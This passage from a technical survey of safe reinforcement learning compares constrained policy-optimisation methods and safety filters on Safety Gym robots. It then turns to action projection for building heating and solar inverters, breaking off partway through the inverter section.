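Training alternates between two updates. The robot runs its current policy for a batch of episodes (about 30 for Point and Car in the original experiments), and a standard learning algorithm changes the policy slightly to increase the reward minus λ times the violations. Then the program changes the price, with a step size η:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η ( C − d ) )

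The penalty weight rises while the robot exceeds its cost budget and falls while the robot is under it. Training adjusts the weight about 330 times over 10 million steps.

The method tends to oscillate, for the same reason that no fine kept exactly a quarter of Arizona's roads bad. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut, which earns 20 with 40 violations, or a detour, which earns 10 with none. The two are equally good when the penalty per violation is 0.25. Below that, the robot takes the shortcut, and with η = 0.002 the penalty rises by 0.03 after each batch. Above it, the robot takes the detour and the penalty falls by 0.05. In the long run the robot takes the shortcut in five batches out of eight, which averages 25 violations. But each policy has either 40 violations or none, so the result depends on when training stops.

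Neural networks change more gradually, which makes the swings smoother but adds a delay. The penalty for each violation keeps rising until violations have come down to 25. The penalty is then at its highest, so the robot goes on to become more cautious than necessary. The penalty then has to fall, and it can fall too far.

A suitable price does exist in theory. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the best price gives the same optimal value as the original problem, provided that some policy stays strictly below the budget. In the example, both routes have a value of 16.25 at a price of 0.25, including the 0.25 × 25 that the formula adds back for the budget. A policy that takes the shortcut five times out of eight has the same return. A neural network can't represent every policy, but if it can closely approximate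 any policy, the optimal values of the two problems differ only slightly.

The theorem assumes that the learner finds the best policy at each price, which nobody can guarantee for a large neural network. It also concerns the optimal value, not the policy. For example, always taking the shortcut is optimal at a price of 0.25, but it breaks the budget. The theorem doesn't limit violations during training either.

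Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) reduced the oscillation with a method from control engineering. The ordinary update adds up all past excesses, which engineers call integral control. Their PID Lagrangian method adds a proportional term and a derivative term. With e for the current excess C − d, the price is

λ = max( 0, K_P e + K_I Σ e + K_D × the latest rise in violations )

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. The proportional term responds immediately to the current excess and disappears when the excess does. The derivative term responds to a trend. If violations rise from 15 to 20 with a budget of 25, the ordinary rule still lowers the penalty, whereas the derivative term pushes it up before the robot reaches the limit.

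### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep every policy during training close to the budget, instead of waiting for a price to catch up. Each update solves a small constrained problem:

maximise the estimated return of π

subject to estimated violations ≤ d, and distance from the current policy ≤ δ

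The estimates come from episodes the robot has already run. Suppose it turns left half the time and right half the time near a hazard. A left turn leads to one more violation than the average at that spot, and a right turn leads to one fewer. If a new policy turned left 40 per cent of the time, the estimated change would be 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2 violations per visit.

The estimate is reliable only for small changes in behaviour, because a robot that turns right more often also ends up in different places, where the old data may be of little use. CPO therefore limits how much the action probabilities can change in one update to a range called the trust region. Within this range, it treats return and violations as linear functions of the network's parameters, which makes the problem quick to solve.

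When no policy in the trust region meets the budget, CPO takes a recovery step that ignores reward and reduces violations as much as the region allows.

*SB-TRPO* gives an example in which recovery steps permanently limit reward when the budget is zero. The example can be pictured as a robot outside a corridor. Inside, one action knocks over a vase and another reaches the goal. An untrained robot sometimes knocks over the vase, so entering is risky, and the recovery step never makes entering more likely. A robot that enters half the time at the start can therefore never earn more than half of the best possible reward, even though it could learn to enter and reach the goal without touching the vase.

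### The first results

Ray and colleagues tested two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, both of which limit the size of each policy update. They ran each with and without a Lagrange multiplier and compared them with CPO. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks with dangers, relative to PPO without a constraint. "Excess" is how far the trained robot's violations exceed 25.

| Algorithm (2019) | Return | Excess | Violations during training |
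|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Both Lagrangian methods came close to the budget, but TRPO lost about 70 per cent of its return in doing so. CPO earned a much higher return but exceeded the budget on nearly every task, so it ranks last of the three. This contradicted the original CPO experiments, although Achiam had worked on both. Ray and colleagues blame errors in CPO's approximations and infer that the new tasks are harder than the old ones.

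Return fell further on tasks with more dangers. TRPO-Lagrangian had a relative return of 0.51 on the tasks with fewer dangers and 0.15 on the crowded ones. On the Doggo tasks its relative return was 0.05, and PPO-Lagrangian's was zero. Without a constraint, Doggo learned to walk and did well. These algorithms probably could not learn to walk and avoid danger at the same time, since it seems unlikely that a walking robot must give up its entire reward to be safe.

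Training was far from safe. Even a robot that used exactly its budget in every episode would commit 250,000 violations in 10 million steps. Ray and colleagues point out that such learners have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. The method should therefore be used in a simulator.

Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with more algorithms. In their results below, the first number is the return relative to PPO. The second is the number of violations divided by the budget, so a value above 1 means the algorithm exceeded the limit.

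| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals | 1.00 / 1.93 | 0.47 / 1.50 | 0.31 / 1.05 | 0.72 / 0.91 | 0.78 / 1.10 |
| Car, goals | 1.00 / 2.38 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.03 / 2.47 | 0.82 / 1.09 | 0.78 / 1.63 |
| Car, buttons | 1.00 / 16.09 | 0.01 / 0.47 | −0.10 / 0.40 | −0.04 / 1.08 | 0.08 / 1.75 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1.00 / 22.00 | 0.58 / 0.89 | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.59 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.48 |

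The speed-limit tasks were fairly easy, and PPO-Lagrangian removed 98 per cent of the violations in them but lost 45 per cent of the reward. Results on the navigation tasks were much less reliable because the layout changes at random.

Ji and colleagues conclude that the PID correction works because the robot went far over the budget less often during training. In their final results, however, PPO with PID met the budget on 9 of the 20 navigation tasks, while ordinary PPO-Lagrangian met it on 14. Damping the oscillation evidently does not guarantee that the policy settles within the budget.

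### Better learners, and a budget for each episode

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, changed the constraint itself. Their method, UCP, penalises only the violations above a limit b in each episode:

E[ max( 0, violations in the episode − b ) ] ≤ 0

An episode under the limit can no longer make up for one over it. With a limit of 25, the policy in Tetteh and Fleming's example now fails because one run in ten exceeds the limit by 75.

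A step through a hazard may be acceptable after 3 violations but not after 25, so UCP adds how much of the limit is left to the robot's state, much as the drone tracked its remaining risk allowance. Each training episode starts with a random limit between 0 and 30, so the operator can later choose a limit without retraining the robot.

The next table compares UCP with three Lagrangian methods, two of which use SAC, another standard learning algorithm. Each cell shows return and violations per episode. The "Level 2" tasks are the crowded versions.

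| Task | UCP | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian | SAC with PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals, level 1 | 25.4 / 12.0 | 16.0 / 21.1 | 16.5 / 24.2 | 20.2 / 29.6 |
| Car, goals, level 1 | 33.3 / 11.0 | 14.8 / 22.6 | 15.4 / 31.7 | 21.0 / 35.6 |
| Car, goals, level 2 | 12.5 / 17.2 | 1.5 / 28.9 | 3.3 / 29.2 | 3.2 / 28.8 |
| Car, buttons, level 2 | 4.7 / 16.0 | 0.4 / 52.7 | 1.6 / 32.4 | 0.6 / 20.4 |

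UCP had the highest return on all 16 navigation tasks and stayed within the budget. But the new constraint explains only part of this. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained a version with an ordinary average budget and no record of the remaining limit. It kept UCP's other improvements, such as a network that predicts the whole distribution of outcomes instead of the average. They compared the versions on the level 1 task of driving Car to goals:

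| Version | Return | Violations | Episodes above 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average budget | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% |
| UCP | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |
| UCP, trained for one fixed limit | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |

The version with an average budget met it and achieved more than twice the return of PPO-Lagrangian. On this task, at least, safety did not require most of PPO-Lagrangian's loss in return, since a better learner avoided that loss under the same budget. The new constraint made bad episodes rarer, at the expense of some return.

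### What a tighter budget costs

Because one UCP policy works with many limits, it gives a direct estimate of how much reward is lost under a stricter limit. HalfCheetah is a running robot with a speed limit.

| Limit | Car, goals, level 1 | Point, goals, level 2 | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33.3 / 11.0 | 10.2 / 15.4 | 3,054 / 25.3 |
| 15 | 32.2 / 6.4 | 7.6 / 7.5 | 3,045 / 14.9 |
| 5 | 30.1 / 2.2 | 3.9 / 4.4 | 3,036 / 4.9 |
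| 0 | 26.2 / 1.5 | 1.0 / 2.8 | 3,027 / 0.0 |

HalfCheetah loses less than 1 per cent of its return when the cost limit drops from 25 to 0. Car loses about a fifth on the easier goal task, and Point loses 90 per cent on the crowded one. For Car, lowering the limit by one unit reduces return by 0.11 between 25 and 15, by 0.21 between 15 and 5, and by 0.78 below 5. The curve gets steeper as the limit tightens, as it did for Arizona's roads. These estimates come from one learning method, so they may overstate how much return must be lost to meet a tighter limit.

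A single count can also hide how much each rule reduces the return. In another experiment, Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave Car separate limits for entering hazards, touching vases and moving vases. With all three limits at zero, the return on the crowded goal task was −0.3. Raising only the hazard limit to 25 increased the return to 2.4, and raising only the limit on moving vases increased it to 6.6. Raising both increased it to 13.3, more than the sum of the two separate gains would predict. A designer who relaxed one rule at a time would therefore underestimate how much the two rules together reduced the return.

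### Why a budget of zero is hard

Even with a limit of zero, UCP averaged 1.5 violations per episode on the easier Car task and 2.8 on the crowded Point task.

When the budget d is 0, the update for the Lagrange multiplier becomes λ ← λ + ηC, and since C can't be negative, λ never falls. The robot stays unsafe for a long time if λ starts too low. If high costs early in training drive λ up, the robot stays overcautious permanently. UCP allows a small tolerance so that λ can fall once the robot is nearly safe.

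Another problem is the lack of data on violations. Suppose a robot now commits a violation in only one episode out of 1,000, and the program updates the policy after each batch of 20 episodes. Only about one batch in 50 then contains a violation. The other 49 contain no evidence of danger, so those updates may move the policy back towards it for a little extra reward.

*SB-TRPO* is an algorithm designed for a zero budget. Before each update, it works out the largest reduction in violations that is possible within the trust region. It then requires only a fixed share of that reduction, usually 75 per cent, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. Suppose the best safety step would remove 2 violations and the best reward step would add 1. The update has to remove 1.5, so it combines 83 per cent of the safety step with 17 per cent of the reward step:

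0.83 × (−2) + 0.17 × 1 ≈ −1.5

A share of 100 per cent gives CPO's recovery step. With a smaller share, the robot outside the corridor can learn the right action inside before it stops trying to enter. For finite MDPs, the researchers prove that an exact version of the update converges to the fewest possible violations and the highest reward among policies that achieve that minimum. The proof does not cover the practical algorithm, which uses estimated gradients.

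They compared it with ten other algorithms on crowded tasks, all with a cost budget of zero. In one task, the Car robot earns reward for driving round a circle without crossing the boundary of a safe area.

| Method | Circle: reward / violations | Circle: safe episodes | Goals: reward / violations | Goals: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 / 0.28 | 99% | 2.1 / 18 | 66% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 8.7 / 22 | 86% | 2.6 / 54 | 45% |
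| TRPO-Lagrangian | 13 / 18 | 81% | 0.29 / 16 | 75% |
| PPO with PID | 1.3 / 27 | 91% | −0.79 / 23 | 69% |
| CPO | 0.96 / 0.98 | 99% | −0.89 / 13 | 82% |

On the circle task, SB-TRPO was as safe as CPO and earned almost eight times the reward. On the goal task it earned a useful reward, but a third of its episodes contained violations, which must have averaged more than 50 per affected episode. None of the algorithms was close to perfectly safe on the harder tasks, and the researchers recommend adding a separate safeguard before anyone uses such a policy.

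UCP with its limit set to zero earned 3.5 on the same goal task with 3.1 violations, and 17.3 on the circle task with 0.1. It did better than SB-TRPO on both tasks, but the two teams used different networks and training set-ups, so the comparison doesn't show which idea is better. The results do suggest that the quality of the learner matters as much for a zero budget as for a budget of 25.

The SB-TRPO paper also tested the older algorithms with a cost budget of 15. On the easier tasks, the robots used the budget and became clearly less safe without gaining much more reward. A positive budget is therefore a poor substitute for a hard constraint, even when it makes training easier.

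*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) addresses the lack of data by changing the safety signal. In its simplest form, the signal for a state is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.90 ten steps before a violation, 0.37 a hundred steps before, and 0 if no violation occurs. The method also uses the size of each violation, so that the signal differs between minor and severe violations. When the update for reward conflicts with the update for safety, the algorithm removes the part of each that opposes the other.

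On an emergency-braking problem, their policy stayed within the limits from every starting state they tested, and its return was on average 1.05 per cent below the optimum. The other constrained methods either had returns further below the optimum or broke the limits. However, the robot has to experience violations before it can learn the signal.

### Slack and the number of samples

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) worked out how much data strictness requires, in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*. They considered problems with S states and A actions, and a simulator that can try any action in any state. If the final policy may miss both the best return and the budget by a small amount ε, the number of samples grows in proportion to

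S A / ( (1 − γ)³ ε² )

apart from logarithmic factors. This is the same as for an ordinary MDP. If the policy must meet the budget without exception, the number grows as

S A / ( (1 − γ)⁵ ζ² ε² )

Here ζ is the slack, the largest amount by which a policy can stay below the budget. They also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

The slack ζ matters because it limits λ, the rate at which return falls as the budget is lowered. A learner with imperfect estimates can be sure of meeting its budget only if it aims for a slightly lower one, which can reduce its return. Let γ = 0.99, with rewards and violations of at most 1 per step, so that no discounted total exceeds 100. Lowering the budget by the whole slack then reduces the return by at most 100, so λ is at most 100/ζ.

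With a slack of 10, each unit of safety margin may reduce return by 10 units. If the learner can lose only 1 unit of return, its margin must be at most 0.1. Its estimates must then be ten times as precise as if it were allowed to exceed the budget by 1, which takes 100 times as many samples. With a slack of 1, the factor is 10,000. A budget of zero has no slack, because violations can't be negative, so the formula gives no finite number of samples.

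Staying within the budget during training also requires slack. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) have the robot learn a model of its own movements. Their program draws many versions of the model that fit the data so far, and it accepts a new policy only if it meets a tightened budget in all of them. As the robot gathers data, the versions become more alike and the program accepts bolder policies. Under certain conditions, every policy during training meets the budget with high probability, and the robot finds a nearly optimal one after a finite number of episodes. The researchers also tested the method on a real robot.

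The guarantee requires a rough initial model, a known limit on its error, and at least one policy that stays below the budget by a fixed margin in every version of the model. A robot in Safety Gym starts with none of these. The safety filter in the next case also relies on advance knowledge, which it uses to correct a robot's actions during training on the same benchmark.

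## A simulated car with a safety filter: does strict safety lower performance?

A safety filter is the control engineer's counterpart of an overriding shield. It checks each action a learner proposes and replaces the unsafe ones, usually in systems with continuous states. Many researchers expect such a filter to make the learner worse at its task. A policy that ignores the filter may keep proposing the same unsafe action, so that the robot jerks back and forth at the edge of the safe set. The filter may also hinder learning. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, explain that once a filter has replaced an action, the robot's action no longer depends on the policy's proposal. Many different proposals then have the same result, which gives the learner little information about how to improve.

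In 2026, Oh and colleagues replied with a theorem that if a filter blocks only unsafe actions, a learner trained under it can eventually do as well as the best safe policy. They also tested the idea on the Car robot from Safety Gym.

### The filter as part of the environment

Let φ(s, a) be the action that the robot carries out when the learner proposes a in state s. Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect if, everywhere in the safe set Ω,

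φ(s, a) is a safe action for every a

φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe

The second line makes the filter most permissive. The replacement for an unsafe action can be any safe action.

The next step is to treat the filter as part of the environment. In this "filtered MDP", the learner proposes a, but the next state and the reward follow from φ(s, a):

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

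When the car is 21 metres from the cliff and moving at 20 metres per second, coasting is unsafe, so the filter brakes fully instead. The learner needs no information about the filter, because in its experience the action "coast" slows the car down in that state.

The theorem guarantees that the robot never leaves the safe set during training, whatever actions the learner proposes. It also guarantees that any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with bounded rewards converges on the filtered MDP. Lastly, it guarantees that if a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered MDP, then running that policy through the same filter in the original problem gives a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

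The first two statements follow as they did for the hot-water tank, because every permitted action leads back into the safe set and the filtered MDP is an ordinary MDP. The algorithm must still meet its usual conditions, such as trying every action often enough.

For the third statement, Oh and colleagues compare two equations for the best achievable value V(s):

filtered: V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

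safe actions only: V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

The filter always outputs a safe action and leaves safe actions unchanged, so as a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same set. Each has only one solution, because applying the right-hand side to any two guesses shrinks the gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. The best values are therefore equal. Running any policy in the filtered MDP also gives the same runs and rewards as taking its filtered actions directly, so a shortfall of ε from the best value in one problem is a shortfall of ε in the other.

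Wen and colleagues had a similar result for finite games. The newer theorem covers continuous states, and it also covers nearly optimal policies, which are usually the best that training can produce.

It is easy to read too much into this. The theorem establishes that

best filtered return = best safe return ≤ best return of any policy

and the inequality can be large. For the car that starts 50 metres from the cliff, a perfect filter leads the learner to the cheapest way of braking, but the price of safety remains. Oh and colleagues describe the trade-off between safety and performance as a misconception, which is right only if "performance" means performance among safe policies. The theorem also concerns the end result of training and leaves open how long training takes, so it does not answer the objection from Cao and colleagues that filters slow learning down.

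### What goes wrong when an assumption fails

The theorem assumes that the filter is most permissive and does not change, that every run starts in the safe set, and that the same filter is present in training and in use. A delivery robot can illustrate most of these assumptions. It earns 5 points for a trip through a gap between two pillars and 2 points for a trip around them.

Suppose the robot is 50 centimetres wide and the gap is 60. A filter that requires 10 centimetres of clearance on each side stops the robot from going through, so it earns 2 points a trip however long it trains. A similar problem arose in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a program learned a filter for a cart that balances a pole. When the researchers left out a term that discouraged unnecessary corrections, the filter still worked but was too restrictive, and the controller performed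 worse.

Suppose the filter blocks the gap for the robot's first 900 attempts, which earn nothing, and an engineer then corrects it. A learner that averages over all its attempts needs another 600 successful trips through the gap before its estimate for the gap reaches 2, the value of going around. Until then it prefers the detour. *FAITH* (2026) describes a method that deliberately breaks the assumption that the filter stays fixed, by learning the filter and the task at the same time. The theorem does not cover this method, although training the task policy only on fresh runs, as the method does, should limit the influence of outdated experience.

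If a run starts outside the safe set, as with the car 15 metres from the cliff at 20 metres per second, no filter can guarantee safety.

The last assumption matters most in practice. Near the cliff, "coast" and "brake" have the same effect under the filter, so a policy that always proposes coasting can be optimal, but it drives off the cliff if the filter is removed. If a stricter filter replaces the original, a delivery robot that has learned to use the gap may stand in front of it and get no reward, even though the detour is still open.

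A policy trained without any filter has the same problem, because it is adapted to a different environment. This is why training the cruise control under its shield saved 39.2 per cent compared with adding the shield later. But retraining from scratch is not always practical. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) starts with a humanoid robot's existing policy and a filter already in service, then trains the policy further, giving it information about the filter's constraints as an extra input.

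### How engineers build filters

A reachability filter starts from the safety margin g(s), which is negative in failure states, and computes the smallest margin the system will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible:

V(s) = min( g(s), max over a of V(s′) )

The safe set contains the states where V is at least zero. For the car, g is the distance to the cliff edge and V = d − v²/20, the distance that would remain after braking fully to a stop. At 21 metres and 20 metres per second, V is 1. Coasting for a tenth of a second would reduce V to −1, so the filter blocks coasting. Full braking would keep V at about 1. This method can give a perfect filter, but exact computation becomes impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions, according to Oh and colleagues. For larger systems, a neural network can learn an approximation of V in a simulator, but without a guarantee.

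A control barrier function h is also positive inside a safe set and negative outside it, but the filter limits how fast h may fall. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the condition for systems that act in steps:

h(next state) ≥ ρ h(current state), with ρ between 0 and 1

The filter picks the action closest to the proposal among those that meet this condition. Suppose that h is the same d − v²/20, ρ is 0.9, and the car is 30 metres from the edge at 20 metres per second. Then h is 10 and must be at least 9 after the next step. Coasting would reduce it to 8, so the filter brakes at about half strength, even though the car has plenty of room. This makes the approach to the edge smoother, but the filter is not perfect because it blocks some safe actions. With ρ = 0, it would block only actions that make h negative.

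Other filters predict what would happen if the robot took the proposed action and then switched to a fallback policy, such as braking to a stop. The filter permits the action if the robot would reach a known safe state without a failure on the way. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such designs by the set of states in which each leaves the controller's action unchanged. That set depends heavily on the fallback. If the fallback brakes at only half strength, the car needs 40 metres instead of 20 to stop from 20 metres per second, and the filter blocks many actions that would be safe with full braking.

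Cao and colleagues changed the moment of intervention instead. Their method, AutoSafe, blends the learner's action with a safe one:

executed action = (1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × safe action

The weight λ on the safe action rises from 0 to 1 as the danger grows, so the learner's proposal still affects the outcome and the learner can still learn from it. In simulated control tasks, AutoSafe matched or outperformed other safe-learning methods, and it learned to balance a real pole on a cart. But blending can rule out safe actions. Suppose a car can accelerate or brake at up to 10 metres per second squared, and the safe action is full braking. At λ = 0.5, the executed action ranges from full braking to coasting, so the car can't accelerate even where that would be safe.

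### The car experiments

Oh and colleagues gave the Car robot two tasks. In Goal, it must drive to a fixed target without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast around a circle inside the wall. The pillars and walls stay in place between episodes, which makes the tasks easier than those in the original benchmark, whose layouts change.

Both filters used a fallback policy and a safety value that neural networks had learned in advance. The value-based filter intervened when the learned value was too low. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action if the car came safely to a near standstill. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learned the task under each filter. For comparison, the researchers also trained CPO with a budget, and SAC without a filter but with each episode ending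 at the first violation. They repeated every training run with five random seeds and counted violations over the first 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

| Method | Violations in training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | None | Level with plain SAC | Highest |
| SAC, value-based filter | Some, but fewer than without a filter | Level with plain SAC | About level with plain SAC |
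| SAC, no filter | Second most on Goal, most on Circle | As above | Below the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower, but caught up with longer training | Very low, later about level with plain SAC |

The rollout-based filter also sped up learning on Circle. Oh and colleagues suggest that a learner driving fast near a wall crashes often, and that the filter replaces those crashes with useful experience. Better learning must also explain the higher final return, because the unfiltered learner could have chosen any policy available to the filtered one. The filter made less difference on Goal, where the direct route is often free of obstacles.

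These results suggest that filters don't always harm learning, but the comparison with CPO is weaker than it looks. CPO usually needs far more data than SAC, and 100,000 steps is 1 per cent of what the original Safety Gym experiments used. CPO also had a smaller neural network.

The zero in the table covers only the second stage of training. Before that, the networks behind the filters trained for 2 million steps in the simulator, where the car presumably had to crash for them to learn about danger by trial and error. The rollout-based filter also needs to simulate the car's future accurately at every step. A real robot would need a good simulator both to train the networks and to run this filter.

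*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to contests. In its game, two four-legged robots each try to reach the opponent's end of a small field. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately. The researchers look for an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching. They prove that an equilibrium of the game with perfect filters is also an equilibrium of the original game if both players keep to safe actions. If a player had a better safe policy, the filter would have allowed it.

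In simulation, robots with a safety filter won more often than robots trained with eight other safe-learning methods. The filtered robot also played against a person in hardware tests. The equilibrium result does not cover opponents who take unsafe risks to win.

### Removing the filter after training

A filter can be too slow to run on a robot, or need information available only in a simulator. *Safety Filtering While Training*, by Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), warns that a learner may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it.

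A policy trained with a safety filter can become very unsafe when the filter is removed. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained SAC to steer groups of robots under a barrier filter. Without the filter, the robots collided in 98 per cent of episodes. SAC had overvalued the unsafe actions it proposed because the filter had always corrected them, and its data contained few near-collisions, so it had little chance to learn how to escape them.

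One remedy is to make interventions unattractive. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) hand control to a backup policy whenever the proposed action is too much riskier than the backup. The learner is told that the episode has ended with a penalty of 1 point. If it comes within ε of the best return in this modified problem, then without the filter its probability of failure is at most ε above the backup policy's, and

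lost return ≤ 2 P / (1 − γ) + ε

Here P is the probability that the best safe policy would have triggered an intervention. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the highest possible return is 100. The learner loses at most 2 points plus ε if P is 1 per cent, but at 50 per cent the bound is 100, which guarantees nothing. An overcautious intervention rule can therefore cause a large loss of return here as well.

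A fixed penalty treats all interventions alike. In *Learn With Imagination*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) instead use a simulator to compare the danger after the proposed action with the danger after the corrected one. They call the difference the "imaginary cost" and train the policy to keep its largest value in each run at or below zero. A small steering correction beside a pillar can then count for more than a large one in open space. Their robots had no violations in training and almost none in tests without the filter. Penalising the size of the correction worked less well.

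If the imaginary cost is never positive during a run, the filter never intervenes, so removing it changes nothing. But training brings the cost to zero only on average, and one positive value can send the robot into states it never reached while the filter was active. Sun and colleagues leave that case to future work. They also assume that the robot's movements are deterministic and that at most one obstacle is dangerous at a time.

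Yang and colleagues trained a humanoid robot with a barrier filter and a reward for meeting the barrier condition. After training, the robot avoided obstacles and climbed real stairs without the filter.

In the tests by Gadipudi and colleagues, however, this approach led to collisions in up to 44 per cent of episodes when several robots with local sensors shared a space. Their own policy learns only from the actions the robots carried out. It also learns to copy the filter's outputs in artificial near-collisions, which can be generated without putting any robot at risk. With local sensors, it had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, which is still consistent with a collision rate of about one in 600. When the robots could observe the whole scene, the same method had collisions in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes in the most crowded setting, with three robots and four obstacles.

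Gadipudi and colleagues also show that small copying errors do not build up, at least for robots that control their velocity directly. If the policy breaks the barrier condition by at most ν at every step, h never falls below −ν/α, where α sets how quickly the filter lets robots approach each other. With ν = 0.1 metres per second and α = 2 per second, a robot can enter its safety margin by at most 5 centimetres. The copied policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot, while the central filter takes 16.9 milliseconds for a team of 20. A policy trained with three robots had no collisions in teams of up to eight.

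### When the dynamics change

A safety filter built for a dry road is unsafe on a wet one. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a shield that estimates the dynamics while the robot is moving. In its Safety Gym experiments, gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping changed between episodes, and the robot could not observe them.

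The shield predicts the next state with a weighted sum of neural networks trained in advance. It fits the weights to recent movements, which is quick because the networks themselves stay fixed. The policy receives the weights as an extra input, so it can adapt along with the shield. If the current safety margin is large enough, the robot simply carries out the policy's action. Otherwise, which was the case on about 7 to 29 per cent of steps in the experiments, the shield samples several actions from the policy and calculates a score for each:

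score = predicted safety margin − 2LΓ

L limits how much the safety margin can change when the state changes. Γ is an estimate of the prediction error, which the program adjusts so that actual errors exceed it only about 2 per cent of the time. When predictions have recently been poor, the shield therefore keeps the robot further from danger. The shield picks at random from the highest-scoring actions with a positive score, or takes the highest-scoring action if no score is positive.

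Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + e (1 − δ)

where δ is the probability that the prediction error exceeds Γ, and e accounts for steps on which the shield finds no safe action. Even with e = 0, a δ of 2 per cent allows 20 violations in an episode of 1,000 steps, which is close to the usual Safety Gym budget of 25. With e = 5 per cent, it allows 69. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than a hard constraint. The shield also usually looks only one or two steps ahead, so it can miss the point at which a fast robot has to start braking.

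In the experiments, the shield worked best when combined with a training objective that steered the policy away from risky actions. This combination balanced return and violations better than six other methods, even though those methods received the hidden parameters as inputs. The advantage persisted when the parameters went beyond the training range. Episodes took 5 to 45 per cent longer to compute than with the unshielded policy. All tests were in simulation, with three random seeds. The prediction networks needed 1,000 episodes of earlier data.

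## Building heating and solar inverters: replacing an action by the nearest safe one

A building's heating costs least when it is off, but then the people inside get cold. In *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*, Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem with action projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. They also used it to control solar panels, which should deliver as much power as possible without pushing the grid's voltage too high.

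The building is a simulated space of 600 square metres, modelled on one at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and heated by hot water. Every 15 minutes the controller sets the water temperature, between 20 and 65 degrees Celsius. While people are present, the room has to stay between 21.9 and 25.5 degrees, and a wider range applies when it is empty. The cost of a step is the water temperature, because heat demand rises in proportion to it.

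To predict which settings are safe, the researchers fitted a linear model:

next room temperature = A × room temperature + B × water temperature + D × (weather and occupancy)

A neural network proposes water temperatures for the next three hours, and a program changes this plan as little as possible to keep the predicted room temperature within its limits. The heating system applies the first setting, and 15 minutes later the network proposes a new plan. On new data, the room temperature predictions had a typical error of 0.14 degrees.

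The network began by imitating a simple controller that turned up the heating only when the working day started, so mornings were too cold. With the projection added, the building warmed up before people arrived, although the network had been given no examples of this to imitate. After a month of further learning, the network kept the room near the lower end of the permitted range.

The table compares the controllers over one winter. Discomfort is the predicted percentage of people dissatisfied with the temperature. The building code limits this percentage to 10 per cent.

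| Controller | Heat used (existing controller = 100) | Average discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 100 | 9.5% |
| Earlier learner with a comfort penalty | 85 | 11.7% |
| Improved simple controller | 82 | 9.7% |
| Gnu-RL, another earlier learner | 79 | 9.6% |
| Projection, no further learning | 87 | 8.6% |
| Projection, ignored by the learning updates | 83 | 9.2% |
| Projection, included in the learning updates | 76 | 9.7% |

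The full method used 4 per cent less heat than Gnu-RL, which aimed for a fixed temperature instead of the permitted temperature that needed the least heat. But the standard deviation across the method's five training runs was larger than this difference, so the evidence for a saving is weak. The 8 per cent gap between the last two rows is more interesting, because those controllers started from the same network and used the same projection.

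The room still got too cold on some winter mornings, when even three hours of full heating was not enough. Planning further ahead would help, as it would have helped the car that braked too late.

### Solar power without excess voltage

An inverter connects solar panels to the grid. When a neighbourhood's panels produce more power than it uses, typically around noon, the voltage rises. The controller can respond by curtailing the panels' output, which wastes solar power, or by changing the inverters' reactive power, which does no useful work but shifts the voltage.

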